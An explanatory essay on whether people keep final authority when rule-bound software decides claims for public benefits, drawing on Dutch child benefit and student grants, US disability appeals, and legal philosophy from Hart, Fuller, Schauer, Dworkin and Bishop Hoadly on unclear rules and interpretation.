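# Human final authority over rule-bound AI systems that administer public resources

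## What does it mean for people to have the final say over a system that allocates public resources?

Governments allocate child benefit, student grants, housing allowances and home care according to written rules, and software now applies many of those rules to individual claims. A rule-bound system is software that allocates a resource by applying rules people wrote. It may execute rules that programmers have turned into code, score people, or read policy written in ordinary language. Final authority over such a system is the power to decide what the rules mean and what happens in a case, so that no one else can overturn the decision except by changing the rules. Legislators, ministers, caseworkers and judges each hold part of that power.

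### One claim, from birth certificate to payment

When a couple in the Netherlands register the birth of their first child with their municipality, the child benefit process starts before they have claimed anything. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) follows such claims through the system. The municipality records the birth in the population database, and the child gets a unique number. The data then go to the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), which pays child benefit, and software there prepares an application. The parents receive a letter within three to six weeks, according to SVB's *How to claim child benefit*, and they log in and submit the claim. Software checks the data against the conditions in the General Child Benefit Act and produces a decision. If the claim is approved, SVB pays €295.07 after the end of each quarter for a child under six, at the 2026 rate given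 in SVB's *Child benefit amounts and payment dates*.

Quite possibly no official has looked at the file. Zouridis and colleagues found that the computer decided 77% of applications in 2014. The Dutch government lists the algorithms its agencies use in a public Algorithm Register. In the *Child benefit* entry, last changed in October 2024, SVB reports that 90% of its decisions are fully automatic, though the two figures may not count quite the same thing. After the first payment, the software adjusts the amount when the child turns six and again at twelve, and the parents see the underlying decision only if they ask for it. SVB also passes the result to another public body, whose computers start preparing a means-tested supplement.

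People are involved at a few points. In 2014 civil servants handled the cases that the software had flagged as possible fraud, and those with a foreign element where the database lacked the data. SVB also asks separated parents who share the care of a child to contact it. It counts them as co-parents if the child lives with each parent for a "more or less" equal amount of time and both pay "roughly the same". According to SVB's *Objecting to a decision*, a parent who disagrees with a decision phones the agency first and can then request a formal review. If the objection is rejected, the parent has six weeks to appeal to the District Court, and a case that goes on to the higher court can last more than a year, according to *Appeal a benefit decision*, a guide for claimants from Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary.

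SVB writes in its register entry that a human and an algorithm would reach the same outcome because "both follow the law". That is probably right for a child born in Utrecht to two resident parents, but it is less obvious for the separated parents, because somebody has to decide how much inequality still counts as "more or less equal".

### Three kinds of rule-bound system

Child benefit runs on coded eligibility rules. Programmers turn the conditions in the law into a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question or to a result. In his lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives the simpler example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills that runs on "if A, then B" logic. He does not count such software as artificial intelligence. Still,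 coded rules calculate €15.8 billion a year in allowances for 5.7 million households in the Netherlands, according to a government letter to parliament (Officiële bekendmakingen).

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, distinguish laws with an if/then structure, which translate easily into code, from laws that only list the interests an official must weigh. With the second kind, a programmer has nothing definite to encode until somebody decides how much each interest counts.

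A scoring instrument uses numbers to weigh a claimant's needs. An assessor interviews the claimant and records answers about matters such as mobility and memory. Software converts the answers into points and uses them to assign a funding level. Australia's aged-care tool sorts people into eight levels this way, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Suppose the cutoff between two levels were 60 points. A woman who scored 59 would get less care than a neighbour who scored 60, because of weights and a cutoff that other people chose before the assessor arrived. Unless the rules provide otherwise, the assessor controls only what goes into the calculation.

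An agency can instead give a large language model, a program that produces text in response to ordinary-language instructions, its written policy and a claimant's file, then ask what the policy implies. Nobody has to turn "roughly the same" into a percentage first, and how the model interprets the phrase becomes clear case by case. Sales points out that civil servants without technical training can use these models, which makes adoption much easier. He cites a 2024 survey by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, in which few government bodies had deployed AI widely but 70% were piloting it or planning to. The survey covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how many agencies use, or would use, a language model to apply benefit policy.

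### Five powers inside "the final say"

When a minister promises that humans will keep the final say, the promise could refer to any of five powers.

| Power | Who usually holds it | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and amending the rules | The legislature for the statute, the ministry for detailed regulations | All future cases |
| Interpreting the rules | The ministry or agency from day to day, the courts in the end | Every case that turns on the disputed wording |
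| Overriding one result | The front-line official, where the rules allow it | One case |
| Reviewing a result on appeal | The agency's objections staff, then a tribunal or court | One case, and sometimes later ones like it |
| Suspending the system | The minister or the head of the agency, sometimes under pressure from a court or an ombudsman | All cases until it restarts |

Here, a rule is a general statement, fixed before a case arises, that attaches a result to certain conditions. Discretion is room to choose between outcomes that the rules permit. Zouridis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a business has breached the fire safety conditions of its permit seriously enough for the permit to be revoked. Two conscientious officials could decide differently and both stay within the law. Interpretive authority is the power to say what a rule means when its wording does not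 settle a case, a gap that legal philosophers trace to the "open texture" of language. Writers on bureaucracy often use "discretion" for both. The difference matters here because a legislature may intend to leave officials a choice about permits without realizing that it has also left them to decide what the word "equal" means.

An override replaces the system's result in one case with a human decision. Officials often get this power from a hardship clause, which lets them depart from a rule when its result would be unreasonable for the person concerned. Some laws also require a person to take part in the decision. A veto is weaker because it lets someone reject a proposed result or policy but not replace it. According to Bovens and Zouridis, Dutch student-grant officials were left with roughly this power by the early 1980s. The computer proposed a decision, which the official could accept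 or reject. Officials were still formally responsible for assessing each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept.

The value of a veto depends on what happens when someone rejects the system's proposal or switches the system off. When SVB's software cannot process an application, staff take over the file, which is manageable for a minority of cases but would be much harder for all of them. The scheme had just under two million claimants in 2014, and an agency that no longer employs enough caseworkers to handle them by hand cannot easily switch its system off, even if the law allows it. What happens during a challenge also matters to claimants. According to Rechtspraak's guide, if an agency stops a benefit and the claimant sues, the benefit stays stopped during the case unless a judge grants interim relief.

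Review on appeal differs from an override because judges often have a narrower role than a caseworker who is free to change the decision. In English law, as Sales explains, a court will generally not consider the merits of a decision. It asks whether the procedure was proper, whether the official acted within their legal powers, and whether the result fell within the range of reasonable responses. A Dutch judge can go further and replace the agency's decision with a ruling. The judge can also send the case back for a fresh decision, or annul the decision while leaving its legal effects standing, so winning may not improve the claimant's position.

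An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, typically cannot replace a decision or stop a system. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman is investigating complaints about the aged-care tool, and the Open Forum article calls on the government to pause it.

A state can hold one of these powers completely and lack another. Since 1990 the Netherlands has handled ordinary speeding offences under administrative law, with a fixed fine for each excess speed. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and software at a central collection agency turns the file into a fine. Parliament can change the tariff at any time, and a driver can appeal to the public prosecutor, a person who looks at the case. But according to Bovens and Zouridis, writing in 2002, a prosecutor could no longer reduce the fine on proof that a traffic sign was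 missing, as one would once have done, because the law did not permit it and the organisation had no means of doing it. People had written the rule and could repeal it, but on their account nobody could make an exception to it for a driver in that position.

### From deciding cases to designing decisions

Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that front-line officials make policy as well as carry it out. The idea dates from the late 1960s (Chang and Brewer 2022). A welfare office never has enough time or money to examine every claim fully, and its rules never cover every applicant's circumstances. Officials cope by developing routines. Over thousands of claims, those routines and the officials' decisions "effectively become the public policies they carry out", in Lipsky's words.

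On this view, the caseworker holds much of the final say, including some that no legislature meant to give away. This sometimes worked out badly. Bovens and Zouridis report that officials in the old Dutch student-grants department gave a young woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

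Computers reached that department in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating each step then forced officials to standardise the step before it. Printed decisions required templates, and templates required categories of case. With those categories, officials could assess most applications by a standard method, which fixed in advance the facts the department had to collect. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the whole assessment process in detail. Form processors replaced the officials who had decided grants, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

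Bovens and Zouridis call the end point of this process a system-level bureaucracy. Case managers no longer form the core of the organisation, and system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts now hold the kind of power Lipsky described. They choose which definition to use, how to make a vague term precise and which databases to connect. For example, designers built one reading of the rules on students' travel expenses into the grant software, and the administrative court later rejected it. That reading applied to every student whose claim raised the point, whereas a caseworker who misreads a rule affects only the people in one caseload.

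"From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies" (2002) presents much of this as a gain. Software does not take account of whether an applicant arrived by car, and research cited in the article found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems fully supported them. The article limits its claim to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing will change in the same way. Even within those agencies, front-line discretion may not have disappeared as thoroughly as the article suggests. Zouridis and colleagues report later Dutch research in which officials kept some freedom to interpret and choose, though less visibly than before, and note that staff in complex areas of law can still influence a result through how they enter the facts.

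They add that formal authority has not moved. A software engineer works under the powers of a minister or senior manager, just as a caseworker does, and a new application or a new link between databases still needs a decision from above. But their study of child benefit and income tax found that the software in both was old and that staff had patched and extended it for years. As a result, the decision rules had become virtually untraceable, and even IT experts could not separate them from the surrounding process. It is hard to see how a minister exercises much interpretive authority over a rule that nobody can find in the code.

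Two arguments about final authority start from this situation and reach opposite conclusions.

One view is that people remain in control because they write the rules and the system only applies them, so every result stems from a choice that a legislature or ministry made and can reverse. On this view, the system has no authority of its own as long as people can amend the rules, hear appeals and switch the software off.

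The other view is that no set of rules settles every case, so whoever or whatever makes the choice when the rules give no clear answer decides who gets the money. If the software makes that choice and officials lack the power or time to correct it, people can write the rules and still lose the final say over how they are applied.

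## Why might rules written by people be enough to keep control?

The argument that written rules keep people in control even if no one looks at each file has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A body that answers to the public writes the rules that decide who gets the resource.
2. The system applies those rules to the facts of each claim and adds nothing to them.
3. Anyone who questions a result can trace it back to a rule and a set of facts.
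4. The same body can amend the rules, or stop using the system, whenever it dislikes the results.
5. So the system holds no power of its own, and final authority stays with the people who write the rules.

Dutch child benefit shows how written rules can keep people in control. A couple with a newborn can trace their €295.07 to a published rate and a date of birth. If the government raises the rate, a programmer changes a figure and every family gets the new amount, without anyone having to retrain or persuade caseworkers. It would be strange to say the software decided how much support the family should have, since the government set the rate.

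Human officials often do worse on premise 2 because they can apply private rules, as the head of the Dutch student-grants department did in the case of the student's car.

### Rules against case-by-case judgement

In *Bureaucracy*, the German sociologist Weber (1921) described offices that work by general rules and keep written files. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and people can appeal upwards. An office with the power to regulate a matter can only set general rules for it, not issue a separate command for each case. Weber contrasted this with older states, in which rulers granted privileges and favours one person at a time. He added that a higher office does not normally take over the work of a lower one. On this account, ministers controlled their clerks through rules and supervision long before there were computers, without deciding individual cases themselves.

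The economist Hayek (1944) made the moral case in *The Road to Serfdom*. Under the rule of law, he wrote, government is "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people can foresee how it will use its powers and plan their lives accordingly. He wanted officials to have as little discretion as possible. He even thought that applying a rule without exception mattered more than what the rule was, as with driving on the left or the right.

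Hayek's argument is hard for a benefits agency to rely on, though, because he believed that a policy aimed directly at distributive justice would destroy the rule of law. To bring different people to the same result, the state has to treat them differently, as a tool that allocates home care by need does. He also denied that legality was enough. If a statute lets a board do as it pleases, the board's decisions are all legal but may still be arbitrary. Premise 1 therefore requires rules with some content, and a law that merely authorises an agency to use a system would not satisfy it.

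In *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules*, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia (1989) wrote about law that judges make. He admitted that every rule fits a few cases imperfectly and that only courts free of such rules could do perfect justice, but he thought people overrated perfection. He observed that children will accept a ban on television, but not a ban that applies to one of them while a brother or sister watches. He also valued predictability enough to say that even a bad rule is sometimes better than none.

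Scalia's remaining reason bears most directly on control. A judge who announces a general rule constrains himself as well as the lower courts, because he cannot abandon the rule when the next case offends his political preferences. Scalia wrote that "only by announcing rules do we hedge ourselves in," since a judge who decides "on balance" remains free to follow those preferences.

The same holds for a ministry. Suppose SVB decided that "more or less" equal care meant at least 40% of the nights. Caseworkers could no longer apply their own sense of equality, and managers could no longer quietly make an exception for or against one family. They would have to change the figure for everybody, where others could see it. The rule-writers would gain control over the policy but give up control over individual cases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the 40% rule gives tolerable results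 for nearly all families.

### The algorithm as a thermometer

American administrative lawyers make a version of this argument. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency make rules only if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) concluded that the doctrine would be no serious obstacle to Congress letting agencies hand decisions to machine-learning algorithms, which find patterns in data and use them to make predictions. No court had directly addressed the question at the time.

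They reason that such an algorithm cannot run until somebody gives it an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise. Courts have upheld statutes that told an agency only to act in the "public interest". A goal precise enough for a computer is more definite than that, so it should satisfy the courts too.

Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that automation could make government more accountable. An agency that automates its decisions and wants to trade some accuracy for more proportionate outcomes between racial groups must state the tradeoff in numbers, whereas a human office can leave it unstated for years.

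A harder objection is that the Supreme Court has condemned delegating lawmaking power to private firms, and a machine might seem even further from Congress than a firm. Coglianese and Lehr reply that courts distrust private firms because firms have interests of their own, whereas an algorithm maximises whatever officials specify. Officials also keep ultimate control, since they can reject a result, change the specification or "pull the plug".

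Finally, they compare the algorithm to a measuring instrument. Food-safety officials who use a thermometer to work out how cold to keep fish have not delegated anything to it. In a case about radio ownership, a federal appeals court let the communications regulator rely on audience figures from Arbitron, a private company. The regulator remained the sole judge of whether a combination of stations served the public interest.

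The comparison with a measuring instrument suits some benefit decisions better than others. A child's age is much like a temperature, because anyone can check it against the birth register. No register holds the correct score for "need for care", because somebody had to decide how many points memory loss should carry. If officials made that decision, as they may well have, the argument still works, but it rests on their choice of weights rather than on the comparison.

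The legal test is also easy to pass. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that courts have required little to find an intelligible principle, and that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only a couple of times, all during the New Deal. An agency could therefore satisfy the doctrine while its officials exercised very little control. Coglianese and Lehr also accept that officials may be unable to monitor a fast system as it runs, and could then modify or disable it only afterwards.

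Coglianese and Lehr make another concession, about due process, that matters more for public benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their payments. They think this ruling might still bar machine learning for state welfare benefits, even if it would be lawful elsewhere.

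Their argument seems, if anything, stronger for coded eligibility rules, where people write each step as well as the goal. It is weaker for a language model that reads policy. Coglianese and Lai point out that an agency cannot give a machine-learning algorithm a vague goal such as fairness, but must first define it, for example as favourable outcomes in proportion to each group's share of applicants. A language model will accept the word "fair" without a definition, so nobody has to write one.

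### How much do human decision-makers differ?

Coglianese and Lai argue that an automated system need not be perfect so long as it does better than the people who now do the job. Disability benefits provide some of the best evidence of how well those people do it.

In the United States, someone who disagrees with the initial decision on a Social Security disability claim can eventually get a hearing before one of the Social Security Administration's roughly 1,500 administrative law judges. FEDweek's *Audit Finds Wide Range of Performance by ALJs* (2017) reports that an earlier audit selected 24 judges for their unusually high or low allowance rates and caseloads, and found that the share of claims they allowed ranged from 8.6% to 99.7%. These rates aren't adjusted for the strength of the claims, which may have differed between judges.

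The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated how much the outcome of a disability claim depends on the judge. The statistical model in GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) held constant certain characteristics of the claimants, judges and hearing offices. The allowance rate for a typical claim, one that was average in every other respect GAO analysed, could vary by as much as 46 percentage points if different judges heard it. A gap of that size would give the same typical claim a 25% chance of success with one judge and a 71% chance with another.

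This figure is the outer range, and most pairs of judges presumably differ by less. It also comes from appeals, which probably include more borderline claims than the initial stage does, so there is little reason to expect the same spread among officials who process child benefit. *New study from GAO Social Security* (Biggs, 2018) quotes a GAO summary in which SSA officials called the variation unsurprising given the complexity of appeals and judicial discretion. A legislature that wants judges to weigh evidence must accept some disagreement, but it is hard to believe that Congress meant to accept a gap of 46 points.

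Having a representative also seems to matter. GAO found that judges allowed benefits to claimants with a representative, such as a lawyer or a family member, at nearly three times the rate of those without one. Some of this difference may arise because lawyers choose stronger cases.

Medical experts disagree too. *Inter-rater agreement of disability evaluation* (Barth, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on how far health professionals agree on a person's eligibility. According to *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, the review covered 23 studies from 12 countries and found low to fair reproducibility in judgements of work capacity.

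That article distinguishes two meanings of "reproducibility". Reliability is how well assessors can tell claimants apart despite measurement error, and agreement is how close their actual ratings are. Suppose one doctor rates three claimants as 30%, 50% and 70% able to work, and a second doctor rates the same people 50%, 70% and 90%. Reliability is high because both doctors rank the claimants in the same order, but their ratings don't agree. If the benefit goes to anyone rated below 60%, the middle claimant qualifies under the first doctor's rating but not the second's.

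Training does not reliably make psychiatrists agree when they evaluate work disability. Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues (2019), in *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability*, ran two studies of reliability and agreement among psychiatrists. A related analysis, *Functional Interviewing Was Associated With Improved Agreement Among Expert Psychiatrists*, describes low reproducibility even among psychiatrists trained in a semi-structured interview about what the claimant can still do at work. In practice the psychiatrists had barely explored that subject, but when an interview covered more of it, the experts who judged the claimant agreed more closely.

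The 23-study review likewise found higher reproducibility when assessors followed a structured procedure and recorded their findings in a structured form. This supports using rules more than it supports using software, because an agency can give its assessors a fixed procedure and still leave the decision to them.

### Why consistency gives the rule-writer control

If a claimant's result depends on which judge hears the case, the judge is setting part of the policy. Suppose Congress tightened the definition of disability so that a typical claimant's chance of an award fell by five percentage points. Congress could see the change in the national average, but having a different judge could change an individual claimant's chance by up to nine times as much. The front-line officials Lipsky described made policy through the sum of their decisions. Applying a rule consistently returns some of that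 power to the people who wrote it.

Legislators treat inconsistency between judges as a problem of control. In June 2011, several members of the House subcommittee on Social Security asked the inspector general of the Social Security Administration (SSA) to examine how well the agency could review judges with unusual allowance rates, according to *SSA's Review of Administrative Law Judges' Decisions*. SSA now conducts five types of review of judges' decisions. The spread in allowance rates between judges narrowed from 2007 to 2015, and FEDweek reports that the change was attributed to better quality assurance and more training. GAO found that some of the reviews may overlap and that SSA had not systematically evaluated them, so it is difficult to know which helped.

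Software can achieve the same end more directly. Coglianese and Lai argue that a single national algorithm could produce more consistent results than many separate officials, and that it may be easier for an agency to fix the algorithm than to retrain its staff. Australia's health department also cited consistency when it defended its decision to stop assessors from overriding the aged-care tool.

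Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* warns that people may treat equal cases differently, while machines may overlook differences that should affect the decision. The essay accepts more of the second risk to reduce the first. It would even relax the rule of public law that stops officials from restricting in advance how they use the discretion the law gives them. But it makes this conditional on technology so good that human intervention would make decisions worse, and it presents no evidence that any benefits agency has reached that point. It also assumes that people have already settled the principle by which the agency allocates the resource.

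A consistent system also repeats a mistake in every case, as the Dutch grant software did with students' travel expenses. GAO's 46-point spread shows that judges differ, but not which of them decided correctly. A program that copied the strictest judge would eliminate the spread and might wrongly refuse thousands of people. Consistency gives the legislature control only if the system applies what the legislature enacted.

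### What the argument assumes

The argument from written rules depends on four factual claims, each of which could be true of one scheme and false of another.

*The rules settle the cases.* An agency could test this by giving a random sample of claims, with the facts agreed, to several competent lawyers who work separately. If the rules do settle the cases, the lawyers will reach the same result in nearly every case from the wording alone. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Frederick Schauer give reasons to expect that the wording will leave some cases open. The practical issue is how many there are and how much money depends on them.

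*The software matches the rules.* The agency could run the same sample through its system and compare the results with the lawyers' answers. A mismatch in a clear case means either a coding error or a reading of the rule that nobody with authority approved. The test has to cover both routine and unusual combinations of facts, since a system could decide every ordinary family's case correctly and still get most separated parents' cases wrong.

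*Someone can correct a wrong result in time.* To establish this, auditors would need to take a set of results known to be wrong and count how many had been noticed and corrected by someone with the power to change them. A right of appeal on paper is not enough. Auditors would also need to compare the delay with how long the claimant could manage without the money, because a correct ruling after a year may come too late for someone who has already lost their home.

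*The rule-writers can see the system's effects.* Parliament can fix only the problems it knows about, so a ministry should be able to say how many people a particular clause excluded last year and whether it meant to exclude them. *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* argues that even policymakers need considerable education and help to make sense of the results of complex models, including older ones. Hayek saw a virtue in some of this ignorance, because lawmakers who cannot foresee whom a rule will help find it easier to be impartial. That may be right when they draft the rule, but once the system has been running for a year, they need to know whom it has harmed, or they will have no reason to amend the rule.

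## Can written rules settle every case?

The argument from written rules works only if the rules settle the cases. A government might pay a winter heating grant to anyone "aged 65 or over who lives alone". A widow of 71 with nobody else at her address qualifies, and a man of 40 does not. Another applicant, aged 70, has a son who works nearby and sleeps at her house four nights a week and at his own flat the other three. The words "lives alone" don't settle whether she qualifies, but the software will still pay her or refuse her.

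The argument from discretion at the edges of the rules starts with applicants like her.

1. Written rules leave some cases unsettled.
2. The system must still produce a result in each of those cases.
3. Whoever or whatever fixes the result makes the law for that case.
4. If no person sees the case, no person has made that law.
5. So final authority over the unsettled cases has moved from people to the system, even though people wrote every rule.

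Even a small share of unclear cases can affect many people. If 500,000 people apply and the wording leaves 2% of claims unclear, 10,000 decisions depend on someone's reading of the rule. At £300 a grant, those decisions involve £3 million each winter.

### Where the wording runs out

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart was less sure about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He thought people could not use a general word to communicate unless it had some standard instances that nobody doubts. "A penumbra of debatable cases" surrounds this "core of settled meaning".

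Hart later called this feature of rules their open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he wrote that law can govern a large society only because people share an ability to recognise particular acts and things as instances of general classes. A rule stops providing guidance where that shared ability fails.

According to Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture*, H. L. A. Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that language necessarily has this quality. Waismann meant the possibility of vagueness rather than vagueness itself. A word may be clear in every case anyone has met and still become unclear when a new kind of case turns up.

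This limits what better drafting can do. Suppose the ministry adds that anyone who sleeps at the address more than three nights a week lives there. That settles the son's case, and his mother loses the grant. It doesn't obviously settle the case of a nurse who works nights and sleeps at her father's house during the day, or of a lodger in a converted garage that runs off the same boiler. The ministry can add rules for those cases too, but not for cases that nobody has thought of. Bix (1991) explains that Hart considered open texture an advantage because it leaves people free to settle an unforeseen case when it arises and they can see what is at stake.

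Hard cases do not show that most cases are unclear. Hart was arguing against the American legal realists, who doubted that legal rules determine what judges decide. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart thought the realists had spent too long on difficult appeals and had mistaken them for ordinary law. People rarely go to court over a clear case, so judges see a disproportionate number of unclear ones. Suppose 2,000 refused applicants for the heating grant appealed, and half of the appeals depended on the meaning of a word. A judge who saw only the appeals might think the wording was unclear half the time, but those 1,000 cases would be just 0.2% of 500,000 claims. Appeals can also understate how many cases are unclear, because many people with an unclear case will accept a refusal.

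The number of unclear cases also depends on who reads the rules. Schauer points out that some terms have a plain meaning among lawyers that differs from their everyday meaning. If tribunals had ruled for years that a person lives wherever they keep their main home, a benefits lawyer would find the case of the son with his own flat easy. A programmer who had never read those rulings might think the rule left the question open and answer it differently.

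### When clear wording defeats the purpose

Suppose parliament created a grant for older people who live alone, because an older person with no other adult at home has to heat the whole place from one income. A woman of 80 who is raising her nine-year-old grandson on her pension is in exactly that situation, but the software refuses her because she doesn't live alone in any ordinary sense. It pays a man of 66 who lives by himself in a flat, even though his rent includes heating.

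In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) argues that nearly every rule has this problem. A rule covers a broad class of cases because that class roughly matches the rule's purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. In his terms, the heating rule is under-inclusive because it leaves out the grandmother, and over-inclusive because it covers the man with no heating bill.

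In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would do if local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller also imagined a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, yet Fuller clearly thought a judge could free him and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law.

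Fuller argues that a judge who finds a case easy has already used the rule's purpose without noticing. A noisy car should be kept out of the park whether the council wanted quiet or safety, so nobody asks which. Likewise, the 71-year-old widow should get the grant whether parliament was worried about income, cold or isolation. If Fuller is right, wording alone cannot settle any case, so a system that has only the wording has no proper basis for deciding any of the 500,000 claims.

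Words carry enough shared meaning for people to apply a rule correctly without consulting its purpose each time. Schauer replies to Fuller that the truck is a good example only because a truck is a vehicle. If Fuller's patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule against vehicles applied, whatever its purpose. Schauer adds that he can make sense of a New Zealand statute on corporate insolvency, a subject he knows nothing about, because he reads English.

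Still, Fuller identified a check people perform that software may omit. An official who knows the grant's purpose will probably hesitate over the grandmother's claim, even if the official then refuses it. A program that tests only age and household size would refuse it like any other claim that fails those tests.

Whether an official should be able to set a rule aside, and not only hesitate to apply it, is a separate question. In Schauer's account, a rule binds an official only if it gives her a reason to follow its wording even where the wording serves its purpose badly. If she may set it aside whenever she thinks its purpose requires, it is only a rule of thumb. He gives two reasons for sometimes wanting binding rules. First, officials who are free to correct bad results will also change some good ones by mistake, and in some settings they will do more harm than the rule would. Second,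 the power to revise a rule may belong to someone else. The US Constitution requires senators to be at least thirty, for example, and Congress may not raise the age to thirty-five on the grounds that people now mature later, even if that would be an improvement.

Refusing the grandmother is a bad result, but it follows from the words that parliament chose, and parliament can change them. Software that paid her because it had worked out what parliament wanted would take more authority from the rule-writers than software that refused her. Somebody with the power to make an exception has to make it, which is why some statutes give officials a hardship clause. The loss of control that the argument describes occurs mainly in cases like that of the mother and son, where the rule-writers have not chosen a result.

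### Does an unclear case have a right answer?

Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a health inspector who must judge whether a shop's fruit is rotten and then choose between closing the shop and fining the owner. Officials have no such choice of outcome with the heating grant, since anyone who meets the conditions gets £300. They only have to interpret the conditions, particularly "lives alone".

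Hart believed that existing law does not dictate how a judge must decide a case in the penumbra of a rule, so the judge has to choose. He wrote that courts perform a "rule-producing function" at the margins of rules (quoted in Shiner's essay on judicial discretion). This supports the claim that whoever decides such a case makes the law for it.

Hart's American critic Ronald Dworkin denied it. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) distinguished several senses of discretion. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in a weak sense, because he must judge who they are. If he is ordered to take any five men he likes, he has discretion in the strong sense, because no standard governs his choice. In another weak sense, an official has discretion when nobody else can review or reverse the decision.

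Dworkin argued that judges in hard cases have only the weak kinds of discretion, because legal principles still bind them when no rule settles a case. His best-known example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had murdered his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The wording of New York's statute on wills favoured him, but the court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. In later essays Dworkin argued that even hard cases generally have a right answer and that judges have a duty to look for it. On this view, the mother of the part-time lodger either is or is not entitled to her £300, and the official's job is to find out which.

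Christie (1968), in *The Model of Principles*, rejected both Dworkin's conclusion and the division between rules and principles on which it rests. *Riggs* itself is awkward evidence for that conclusion because, as Schauer observes, it long remained the minority view. Many courts knew the same principle and still allowed unworthy heirs to inherit where no statute stopped them, so if the principle did give a right answer, many competent judges missed it.

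Who is right matters less, though, for the question of final authority. Even if there is a correct answer about the son, two officials can disagree about what it is, and the mother gets paid only if the reading that prevails favors her. Dworkin's sense of discretion as a decision that nobody can reverse describes this power well, and the power exists whether or not there is a right answer. The argument therefore needs only the weaker claim that whoever makes the final decision determines what counts as the law in that case, whether they invented it or found it.

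Dworkin's view does change the applicant's position. If she had a right to the grant, an agency that refused it decided her case wrongly and can't excuse the refusal by pointing out that the rule was unclear.

Hart also distinguished a final decision from a correct one. He compared a game that has an official scorer with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses to announce. In the ordinary game the scorer's ruling is final, but the players can still say that he has miscounted, because they all know the scoring rule. Similarly, claimants and officials can call a result from benefits software mistaken, even if nobody has the power to change it, as long as they can compare it with a rule they understand. If they come to treat the software's output as the meaning of "lives alone", they have no separate rule to check it against, as in scorer's discretion.

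### Taking the interpretation back

In March 1717 Hoadly, the Bishop of Bangor, preached *The Nature of the Kingdom, or Church, of Christ* before King George I, denying that anyone could rule the Church in Christ's place. He said that anyone with "an absolute Authority to interpret any written, or spoken Laws" would be "truly the Law-giver", rather than the person who first wrote or spoke them.

Hoadly immediately limited his remark to absolute authority, so it does not by itself refute the idea that people stay in control by writing the rules. In ordinary human societies, he went on, legislators often have to leave interpretation to others. They remain the real legislators because they see what happens in the world, step in when they need to, and can take back the power to interpret. Christ, by contrast, he said, had never intervened to correct anyone's reading since giving his law. An absolute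 interpreter of that law would therefore rule in a kingdom of his own, whether or not he agreed with Christ.

On Hoadly's reasoning, a minister is in control of an agency's software if she would find out about a reading of the rules that differed from her own and stop it. The agency might test the software and find that it applies "lives alone" exactly as she would, but that agreement does not prove she is in control.

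The clergyman William Law, one of Hoadly's opponents, thought Hoadly still made authority sound too dangerous. In *William Law's Defence of Church Principles*, he replied that parents, masters and princes all make decisions that affect other people, but none of them has absolute authority. Similarly, a caseworker, or software whose results an official regularly checks, can interpret a rule for somebody without having absolute authority.

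So authority has not necessarily moved just because no person sees the case. Hoadly's legislators know what the interpreters are doing and have both the power and the will to overrule them. A ministry could be in the same position while its software decides most claims alone. It would have to know that the software counts a four-night guest as a resident, and it would need a way to reopen the claims already decided on that basis.

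Amending a rule does not by itself correct decisions already made under it. If parliament redefines "lives alone" in the spring, next winter's applicants benefit, but this winter's refusals stand unless the new law applies retroactively. A legislature can therefore control a scheme over ten years while the software's decisions remain final for several thousand applicants in one winter.

### Can the system pass doubtful cases to a person?

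The system can send unclear cases to an official. It can pay the widow, refuse the man of 40 and refer the mother and son. This helps, but the system has to pick out the unclear cases first.

Suppose the application form asks "Do you live alone?" and offers two boxes. The mother has to interpret the rule herself before she can answer, and another woman in exactly her position may interpret it differently and tick the other box. The software treats both claims as clear cases, paying one and refusing the other, because it has no information showing that either was in doubt.

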